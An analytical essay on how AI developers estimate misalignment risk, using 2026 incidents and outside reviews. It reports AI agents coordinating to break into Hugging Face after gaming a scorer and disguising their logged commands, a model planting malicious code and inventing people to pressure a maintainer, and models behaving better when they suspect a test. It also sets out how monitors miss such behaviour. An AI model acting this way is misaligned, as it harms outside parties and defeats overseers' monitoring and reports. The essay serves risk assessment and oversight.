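| Kind of misalignment | Probability that it exists | Harm if it exists | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since examples exist | Low | Likely |
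| Unknown and pervasive | Very low | No separate rating | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Rated together with harm | Expected harm is low | Likely |

Mowshowitz calls the formulas accounting identities. They are true by definition, because every misalignment is either known or unknown, and every unknown one is either pervasive or not. But the formulas don't provide the values that go into them, and Mowshowitz's response is "sure, if you could measure these things".

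That criticism is fair, though the formula has a use even when nobody can fill it in. It shows a reader which quantity would have to be small. Consider the middle row, and suppose that "very low" means 1% and that "somewhat likely" to be mitigated means that 40% of the harm gets through. To keep this part of the risk below 1 in 10,000, the chance of catastrophe from unmitigated pervasive misalignment would have to be below

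0.0001 / (0.01 × 0.4) = 0.025,

or 2.5%. This is the one quantity that Anthropic doesn't rate. It is also the one for which a low value is hardest to believe, since it concerns a highly capable model that pursues the wrong aims in most situations and that nobody has caught.

The 1% is also uncertain. Anthropic cites four lines of evidence for its claim that unknown pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. Its experience with earlier models and its alignment assessment (the tests and investigations it runs on each model) each suggest that such misalignment is "unlikely". Its experiments in deliberately training misaligned models and its knowledge of how it trained the current models each suggest that it is "somewhat unlikely".

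How much these add up to depends on whether they are independent. Suppose that "unlikely" means 10% and "somewhat unlikely" means 30%, and that each line of evidence alone would bring a reader from even odds to that figure. If the four are independent, the reader can multiply the odds:

1/9 × 3/7 × 3/7 × 1/9 = 1/441,

which is a probability of about 0.2%. If they all reflect the same underlying evidence, the answer stays at 10%. Both results could pass for "very unlikely" in conversation, yet one is more than 40 times the other. The truth is presumably somewhere in between, because the four lines differ in some ways but share an important assumption.

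### If a model could hide

The shared assumption is the report's first claim, that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Covert capabilities are abilities to deliberately undermine the oversight Anthropic relies on to evaluate and control its models. A model with strong ones could plan and carry out misaligned actions without leaving evidence that monitors would notice.

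Anthropic supports this claim with tests in which its models do badly at reasoning without writing their reasoning down, leaving things out of their written reasoning, disguising their actions and choosing the right moment to misbehave. Mowshowitz thinks the claim is probably true for now, but he worries that the evidence comes from evaluations, because a model with these abilities might recognize an evaluation and do badly on purpose. Some of the company's research into its models' internal activity partly reassures him.

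Much of the rest of the argument is that Anthropic has looked for particular kinds of misalignment and not found them. This is good evidence only if the models can't hide their misalignment. The abilities they would need to hide it would also make monitoring less effective once a model was in use.

Suppose a new model has a 5% chance of being pervasively misaligned. If the model can't hide misalignment, the assessment would catch it 95% of the time, and monitoring would prevent 90% of the harm from any misalignment the assessment missed. If the model can hide misalignment, both figures fall to 10%. The model then passes its assessment.

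Someone who is certain that the model can't hide should now put the chance of misalignment at about 0.26%. Since a tenth of the harm would get past the monitoring, the unmitigated part comes to about 1 in 3,800. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that the model can hide gets a very different answer:

0.05 × (0.9 × 0.05 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9) / 0.957 ≈ 0.0045,

or about 1 in 220. (The 0.957 is the overall chance of a clean assessment.) A 10% doubt about one claim has made the risk 17 times as high, and 95% of it now comes from the possibility that the claim is false. "Unlikely", which is Anthropic's word for strong covert capabilities, is quite compatible with a doubt of 10%.

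Anthropic acknowledges that if the first claim is false, many of the others fail too. The first limitation it lists is that models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes. It also says that models might recognize tests more often than it thinks, that their abilities or inclinations might change suddenly as they grow, and that some context-dependent misalignment might be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. Mowshowitz complains that the company repeatedly concedes objections like his without changing its conclusions.

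One experiment in the report is directly relevant to context-dependent misalignment. Anthropic trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to seek high scores by any means that worked. The model still looked well aligned on tasks where nothing suggested it was being scored, but it cheated often on programming tasks that had no honest solution. It cheated significantly less when the researchers presented the same kind of task as a test for cheating, and it often explained in its written reasoning that passing the test required restraint.

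The result can support either side. It shows that training can produce a model whose faults appear in some settings and recede when it has information about what the examiners want. But the researchers created this fault deliberately, and they could read the model's motives in its reasoning. A model that also hid its motives would be a bigger problem, and the first claim is that no such model exists yet.

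Mowshowitz rejects outright another of the claims, that harm from unknown pervasive misalignment is "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. He argues that if such misalignment exists and Anthropic doesn't know about it, the company's understanding of its models must already be badly wrong, and it would be odd to expect safeguards designed around that understanding to work. In the formula, the share of harm left unmitigated therefore has to be estimated for the case where the misalignment has gone unnoticed. A monitoring system's success on ordinary mistakes is weak evidence of how it would perform in that case.

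Anthropic's case for mitigation is stronger for the other two kinds. It argues that a model would usually have to try many times to do serious damage, and that many of those attempts would be monitored. The monitors would probably notice at least one, and people could then step in. Suppose the monitors catch 40% of attempts. If each attempt has an independent chance of being caught, a model that tries ten times escapes notice only 0.6% of the time. But if the monitors always miss the same kind of attempt, a model that uses only that kind always escapes notice, and the overall chance of escape could be as high as 60%.

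Anthropic has measured how well its monitors work by testing them on examples of bad behavior. The second stage of its system, which filters out false alarms, reduced them by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also discarded most of the genuine detections. Mowshowitz thinks this is probably acceptable if the losses are random but a real problem if they follow a pattern. He also doubts that the company would notice a serious attempt, since it missed real intrusions by its models until it searched old records. Still, the share of harm that monitoring prevents is the quantity in the formula that Anthropic could most easily begin to state as a number.

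### Pathways that nobody listed

The eight pathways cover only part of the total risk. For the rest, Anthropic claims that its "threat modeling is sufficient". It essentially argues that its staff thought carefully about how misalignment could lead to catastrophe, came up with these pathways, and have a good case for each one.

As with any sum of scenarios, bounds on the eight listed pathways don't limit the risk from a pathway missing from the list. The company's formula includes a term for this uncovered risk, which is better than setting it to zero without comment, but the company has not found a way to estimate it. The people who wrote the list can't tell how much they overlooked just by thinking carefully.

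Mowshowitz compares Anthropic's safeguards to a machine learning model, which researchers test only on examples kept out of its training, because success on examples it has already seen proves little. Anthropic knew about its eight pathways when it designed the safeguards, so their success against those eight is weak evidence that they would deal with something unexpected. The evidence would be much better if outsiders thought of eight more pathways and the existing safeguards handled seven of them.

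The list also doesn't fully match real events. Mowshowitz thinks this summer's failures at OpenAI, where AI agents broke into another company's systems, did most of their harm as a side effect of the agents pursuing other goals. Several of the eight pathways describe a model that sets out to do damage, and he finds these almost "cartoonish" compared with what happened. He would also have included cyberattacks among the main threats. Anthropic doesn't consider them catastrophic enough on their own, although cybersecurity incidents led it to raise its misalignment rating.

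Anthropic considers the risk of engineered misalignment low because secretly building a harmful aim into a model would be difficult, and because few people with the means to do it would want a catastrophe. But as Mowshowitz points out, someone who doesn't want a catastrophe might still cause one by introducing a flaw for a limited purpose.

### Choosing the higher rating

Anthropic concluded that, overall, its arguments "likely still support" a rating of "very low", but it chose "low" because the recent incidents had made it less sure of those arguments. Ord and colleagues emphasized that a safety argument may itself be flawed, and this is how a company ought to respond to that possibility.

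Mowshowitz agrees that this much uncertainty would justify "low" even for someone who accepted nearly every claim, but he disputes that "very low" was ever a justifiable rating. The total risk is the sum of three parts, and Anthropic rates one of them, the engineered risk, as "low". A sum can't be smaller than one of its parts, so by Anthropic's own ratings the total is at least "low" before any allowance for doubt. Anthropic could answer that "low" describes a range and that the engineered risk is near the bottom of it, but it can't show this because its ratings have no figures attached.

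If Anthropic had used numbers, readers could also have seen from the adjustment how much the incidents had reduced its confidence. Suppose the risk is 1 in 100,000 if the arguments are sound and 1 in 100 if they are unsound. Raising the chance that they are unsound from 1% to 5% increases the overall risk from about 1 in 9,000 to about 1 in 2,000. If Anthropic had published such figures, a critic could have questioned the 5% estimate.

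Publishing the argument has nevertheless made the rating easier to challenge. Mowshowitz was skeptical of these reports but now thinks he was wrong, because Anthropic disclosed several embarrassing facts it could have withheld. The company also included a review by Claude, which raised concerns that the alignment assessment might be losing its value as a test. Yet the arguments left Mowshowitz slightly less confident that the risk was low, because he assumed they were the best Anthropic could find and he had expected better ones.

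That reaction is reasonable. The ratings are good evidence of what informed staff at Anthropic believe, and outsiders can look for mistakes in the claims behind them. But the ratings do not establish a bound of 1 in 10,000, because several of the quantities have no numerical value, one has no rating, and modest doubt about covert capabilities is enough to raise the result above that limit. Even sympathetic experts can interpret the same evidence differently. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from automated research was low, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the early-warning threshold for that risk.

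### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind's closest counterpart is its 2025 safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose entire argument resembles Anthropic's first claim. Anthropic also considers how likely misalignment is and what would happen if a model did try to cause harm, so its argument has other support if the tests of stealth are wrong. Google DeepMind's case is easier to evaluate because a reviewer only has to judge whether the tests support the company's conclusion.

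OpenAI is more explicit about the limits of its methods. In guidelines on safety cases from September 2026, it describes them as an aspiration and admits that it cannot yet match the rigor of aviation. OpenAI is conceding less than it may seem, because aviation regulators never required proof of a tiny failure rate for complex software. But without failure rates for a model's parts, an AI developer has to rely more on safeguards that limit the damage when something goes wrong.

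*Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI's account of its practice that November, emphasizes protections of this kind. The company now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test the containment. It requires one review before a model moves from research to use by staff and another before release. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

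The 35 seconds is a measurement that outsiders could in principle check. To use it in an estimate of risk, they would also need to know how often someone would recognize the danger and give the order in time. If people noticed only half of all serious escapes before the damage was done, even a system that stopped the model instantly would not prevent the damage from the other half.

OpenAI's standards can stop a release. In September the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, because the model fell short in alignment tests, Reuters reported. But passing those tests would not have shown how much risk remained in the model.

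## How incidents and outside reviewers have tested developers' ratings

A developer that rates its risk as low assumes that its test environments keep its models contained, that a model will seldom do serious harm unprompted, that someone would notice if it did, and that the safeguards run wherever the company thinks they do. Cases that became public in the summer of 2026 cast doubt on each of these assumptions.

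### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on a benchmark of hacking tasks, intending each to work alone. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices reconstructing these events from about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files.

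OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents unsolvable tasks, and these agents looked for ways to fool the program that scored them. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Some joined in even though they recognized the attack was outside their task.

Isolation lets a risk analyst treat each agent separately. Suppose that 1,000 agents each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way into an outside system. If they are isolated, there is about a 10% chance that at least one gets in and practically no chance that ten do. If the first to succeed can tell the others how, there is about a 10% chance that all 1,000 get in. Working together also made the real agents more capable. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, and the group reached milestones that no agent could have reached alone.

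The agents also researched how to alter the records of their actions. In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, an agent had successfully disguised some of its commands, always on a small scale. A developer that reads transcripts to estimate how often its models misbehave would have to allow for this.

According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), testing the finished model could not have caught the problem, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A bound covering only released models would also have excluded it. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that AI companies could no longer guarantee that agents would stay inside their test environments.

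### The British test of Claude Mythos 5

The UK AI Security Institute ran a hacking exercise 122 times on seven models that July, with internet access and without the developers' cybersecurity filters. Its *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations, in ten of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious case, the model tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

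Nine runs in 43 is 21%. The runs weren't independent, because one agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used, so the 95% range for independent runs, about 10% to 36%, doesn't apply. The institute had also misconfigured the task in some runs, and the model wrongly concluded that it could not succeed without exceeding its scope. The institute says it can't tell how likely such behavior is elsewhere. The 21% therefore shows that harmful action can be common in at least some conditions, but it is not a rate for ordinary use.

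The behavior began on July 25, and nobody had set up live monitoring of the exercise. The institute noticed only because its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine on July 28.

In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four similar incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic wrote that its checks before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It had first described three of the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It now thinks the models' reasoning was biased toward that conclusion, and that it should not have relied so heavily on what they said they believed.

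Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. Its new monitors that block actions as they happen catch such behavior reliably, and the filters on a publicly released model would have stopped all three. But the monitors that read a model's reasoning afterward would have missed the incident involving Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that nothing was real. Mythos 5 had not tried to hide its actions, so this failure exposes a gap in the argument for Anthropic's August rating, which relies heavily on its models being bad at hiding misconduct.

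Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the British incident in a simulation. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's notes suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. As they added more, Mythos 5 more often said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person. When they let it continue the task instead, it attacked every time. When they added an explicit instruction not to attack to the notes, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Asking a model whether an action is wrong is therefore a poor way to predict whether the model will do it.

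Six of the seven models in this part of the investigation often attacked in situations where they said attacking would cause harm. The exception was the newer Claude Opus 5.5, but Järviniemi and colleagues think it may have behaved better partly because it was more aware that someone might be testing its alignment. If so, its test results would make it look safer than it is.

### Filters that were off for eleven months

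Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons were off from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access, and that they had been vetted by outside vendors, many of which had inadequate screening. The same setting turned off both blocking and logging, so the company's usual reviews could not reveal the gap.

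Suppose a filter stops 99% of the dangerous requests that reach it. If 1% of dangerous requests take a route with no filter, about 2% get through in total, twice the 1% the developer expects. If half of the dangerous requests take that route, about half get through, and improving the filter would hardly help.

Anthropic later used a Claude model to search the contractors' conversations, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the others came from deliberate safety testing. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. If none of the 50,000 people misused the models, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1 in 17,000 per person. But these contractors were mostly people doing a job, so the bound is of little use for estimating the risk from a terrorist who learned of the gap and applied for a contractor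 job.

The February risk report had not considered the contractor platforms, so this was a real example of a pathway missing from the list. Anthropic concluded that there was an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". That inference is right, and it applies to other developers too. A company that has never found such a gap may have better safeguards or may not have looked as hard.

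### How nuclear regulators use near misses

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) learns from events like these through its Accident Sequence Precursor program. The program began after the Lewis committee, which reviewed the *Reactor Safety Study*, recommended studying near misses. When equipment fails at a plant, analysts mark the broken parts as failed in the plant's event and fault trees and calculate the chance that the remaining defenses would have failed too. In 2002, for example, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a deep hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. The NRC put the added chance of core damage at about 6 in 1,000.

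Analysts can then compare such events with the original estimate. Suppose that plants run for 1,000 reactor-years and have three near misses, with chances of core damage of 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 1,000. A rough estimate of the accident rate is

(0.01 + 0.001 + 0.001) / 1,000 = 0.000012,

or about 1 in 83,000 per reactor-year. If the risk assessment had promised 1 in a million, the analysts would have good reason to doubt it, even though no reactor had melted.

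This calculation requires a nearly complete list of near misses, a measure of exposure, and a model of the defenses that remained. For AI, all three are missing or inadequate. Nobody has an event tree that leads from the Hugging Face attack to 50 deaths. The agents were trying to get a better score, so a catastrophe might have required different aims as well as another failed defense. Given such an attack, one analyst could put the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in a billion, and neither could show that the other was wrong.

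The list of near misses is also incomplete. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed an incident from January 2026, which the company found only in August while gathering material for METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity.

Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is a rate of about 1 in 120 million. But in Anthropic's simulation of one situation that had led to trouble, Mythos 5 was willing to commit a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30% of the time. The first rate is low because most of the transcripts gave the model no opportunity to do such harm, and the simulated rates are high because the researchers designed the test to provide one. To convert either kind of rate into an annual risk, Anthropic would need to know how often its models will encounter such situations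 in use and what would happen if they acted badly.

Near misses are much more informative about the assumption that failed than about the total risk. Suppose an outsider sees an 80% chance that a company's isolation is strong and would fail once in 1,000 years, and a 20% chance that it is weak and would fail every other year. After one failure, the chance that it is weak rises from 20% to about 99%. A risk estimate that relied on strong isolation would then need revising, even if nobody could say what the new estimate should be.

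### What METR found

Outside reviewers can test a developer's argument before an incident does. METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk assessments, beginning with its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). After seeing the unredacted draft, METR agreed that the risk of sabotage was very low but not negligible, though it had doubts about some of the arguments and evidence. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 4.6, found that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly but that parts of the report would benefit from more analysis.

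METR was more critical of the section on automated research in the February 2026 risk report. Models had begun to score near the maximum on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy, so those tests could no longer show how capable a model was. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that Anthropic therefore judged capability mainly from a survey of 16 staff members, and that its conclusion about risk depended on this judgment. METR found that the survey gave little evidence about the overall risk.

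Even if all 16 staff had agreed that a model could not do their jobs, this would only support a claim that fewer than about 17% of similar staff would disagree, by the arithmetic behind the rule of three. They could also all be wrong in the same way. Whether a model can replace a researcher is also a different question from whether it might contribute to a catastrophe.

In response to the criticism, Anthropic drafted changes to the section, and METR updated its review to account for them. This is a modest success for outside review, since the company had to improve a published argument that its own staff had already approved.

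Readers of an outside review may still have to take much of it on trust. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR extensive access but redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative about risk. Anthropic said it made the redactions to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions.

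*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what Anthropic told the public in August with what it told METR. In its public report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It gave METR a central estimate just below 2 and acknowledged that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The difference matters because doubling the pace of progress is one way to cross Anthropic's threshold for automated research, and readers of the public report could not have known how close the company was.

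### When outsiders get to look

Anthropic's policy requires a full external review only if a risk report covers a model that has crossed that threshold and the public version omits information essential to judging the risk. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. Its oversight trust can also demand a review at any time, but had not done so for the August report when Mowshowitz wrote about it. Anthropic voluntarily had METR work on that report.

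In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) uses METR's findings to argue that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in that assessment or see the unredacted evidence.

When the policy does require a review, its terms are fairly strong. The reviewers receive a nearly unredacted report and assess its evidence, reasoning and redactions. Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days, and they may publish anything that isn't confidential. Anthropic also promises that a third party will check about once a year whether it has followed its own procedures, but that check does not cover whether its conclusions are right.

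In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced that staff from four organizations would work inside the company. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months examining whether models try to subvert the controls on them, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's alignment tests capture behavior such as deception. METR will look for misaligned behavior in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will study what happens inside models.

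Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that evaluators would get "employee-like access". Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said the program falls far short of this. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the organizations seemed to have permission to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

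*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms, which contain a useful protection. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't request a removal merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can also explain publicly how any redactions limit its conclusions. However, it can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.

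Companies can withdraw from these voluntary arrangements. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported that Anthropic withheld a new model from the institute that had found the problems with Mythos 5. Illinois will remove some of this discretion in 2028, when it begins requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026).

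An audit would be most useful for checking facts about safeguards. An auditor who traced every route by which people reach Anthropic's models could have found the missing biological filters within days. Auditors would find it much harder to determine whether a model would misbehave in untested conditions, and they would have to use the same methods that developers use.

### Who benefits from a low number

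A company that wants to release a model benefits from a low risk estimate, and it usually produces the estimate itself. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, conclude that under Anthropic's current policy the company will "effectively be grading its own homework". They nevertheless came to view the policy fairly favorably, because Anthropic's risk reports reveal more than other developers publish.

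A company can also change what its thresholds mean. Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons used to cover models that could "significantly help" an attacker, but now covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. According to The Next Web, Anthropic says its models may give relevant attackers significant help but do not meet the new definition. The new wording may well describe the danger better, but the company adopted it when its models were close to the old threshold or past it, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the change improved the threshold or weakened it.

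Anthropic's earlier policy required very costly safeguards, or even a pause, once a model crossed certain thresholds. The company has acknowledged that this gave it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed them.

Reviewers face pressures too. METR takes no payment from developers for these assessments, but it depends on their cooperation. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published. The four developers covered in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* had no right to approve that report, though METR says it did not design the project to provide robust accountability. In the Hugging Face investigation, Wijk and colleagues stood by their conclusions but disclosed that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in again had influenced some of their decisions about the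 text.

One of those investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist at Redwood Research, is much more pessimistic about Anthropic. Greenblatt does not think that Anthropic or anyone else has an achievable path to keeping risk low if AI advances as fast as the company expects. Greenblatt sees no path with more than a 10% chance of keeping the total existential risk from Anthropic below 2%, as a reasonable evaluator would judge that risk in advance. Spread evenly over five years, 2% is about 1 in 250 a year, or 40 times an annual bound of 1 in 10,000.

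Greenblatt was responding to a passage in the risk assessment for Claude Mythos Preview in which Anthropic appeared to say that it had an achievable path to keeping risks low. Anthropic replied that it had meant only the particular alignment failures it had found in that model, and it rewrote the passage. This clarified the company's claim but gave no argument that the future risk would be below 2%. Anthropic's policy suggests another reply, that if the company stopped while others continued, less careful developers could end up in the lead. That might justify going ahead, but it would not make the risk from Anthropic's own models small.

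Like Evan Hubinger's estimate, the claim concerns future systems, so it does not contradict Anthropic's ratings of existing ones. Greenblatt also thinks Anthropic will probably avoid causing an existential catastrophe. The dispute is partly about what anyone could show beforehand. Anthropic would still fail Greenblatt's test if the true risk were 0.1% but no reasonable evaluator could have known this. The 2% figure is itself an expert judgment, with the usual weaknesses.

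### Making a wrong number costly

A company that lost money whenever its estimates were too low would have a reason to make them accurate, and liability is one way to arrange this. In November, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that it was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*). Lawsuits over near misses are useful because a court can hear them while the company still exists. After a large enough catastrophe, the damages would exceed the company's assets, so the threat of paying them does little to discourage the worst risks.

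Investors can also sue over misleading statements when a company sells shares to the public. Cotra points out that Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock offering that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. That is more informative than the August statement that the speed-up was "not yet" a factor of 2. Anthropic's models had improved in the meantime, so the legal risk may not explain the difference, but it gave the company a good reason to be frank.

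An insurer has its own money at stake and would want to inspect a developer's safeguards before setting a price. But insurance would not quickly show whether a very small probability was correct. Suppose a policy pays $1 billion after a catastrophe. The expected cost is $1,000 a year if the annual risk is 1 in 1 million, and $100,000 if it is 1 in 10,000. An insurer that assumed the lower risk when the higher one was true would charge 100 times too little, but it would wait 10,000 years on average before paying a claim. The policy would also cover only the first $1 billion of damage, however many people died.

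Forecasts of near misses could be checked much sooner than forecasts of catastrophes. Before each release, a developer could state the probability of each of several specified failures within a year, such as an agent attacking an outside system or a safeguard turning out to have been off. Suppose it lists 20 independent failures and gives each a 1% chance. If the forecasts are right, the chance of three or more failures is about 1 in 1,000, so three failures in that year would badly damage the developer's credibility. A good record on near misses would be weaker evidence that its forecasts of catastrophes are right.

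A developer could also improve its score by not looking for failures, so someone else would have to count them. Outside investigators would need deep access and, by METR's estimate in The Decoder, weeks or months to investigate a single incident fully. Scoring too soon would also inflate the developer's score. If Anthropic had forecast such incidents for the first half of 2026, judges scoring the forecasts in July would have missed the January break-in, which the company didn't find until August.
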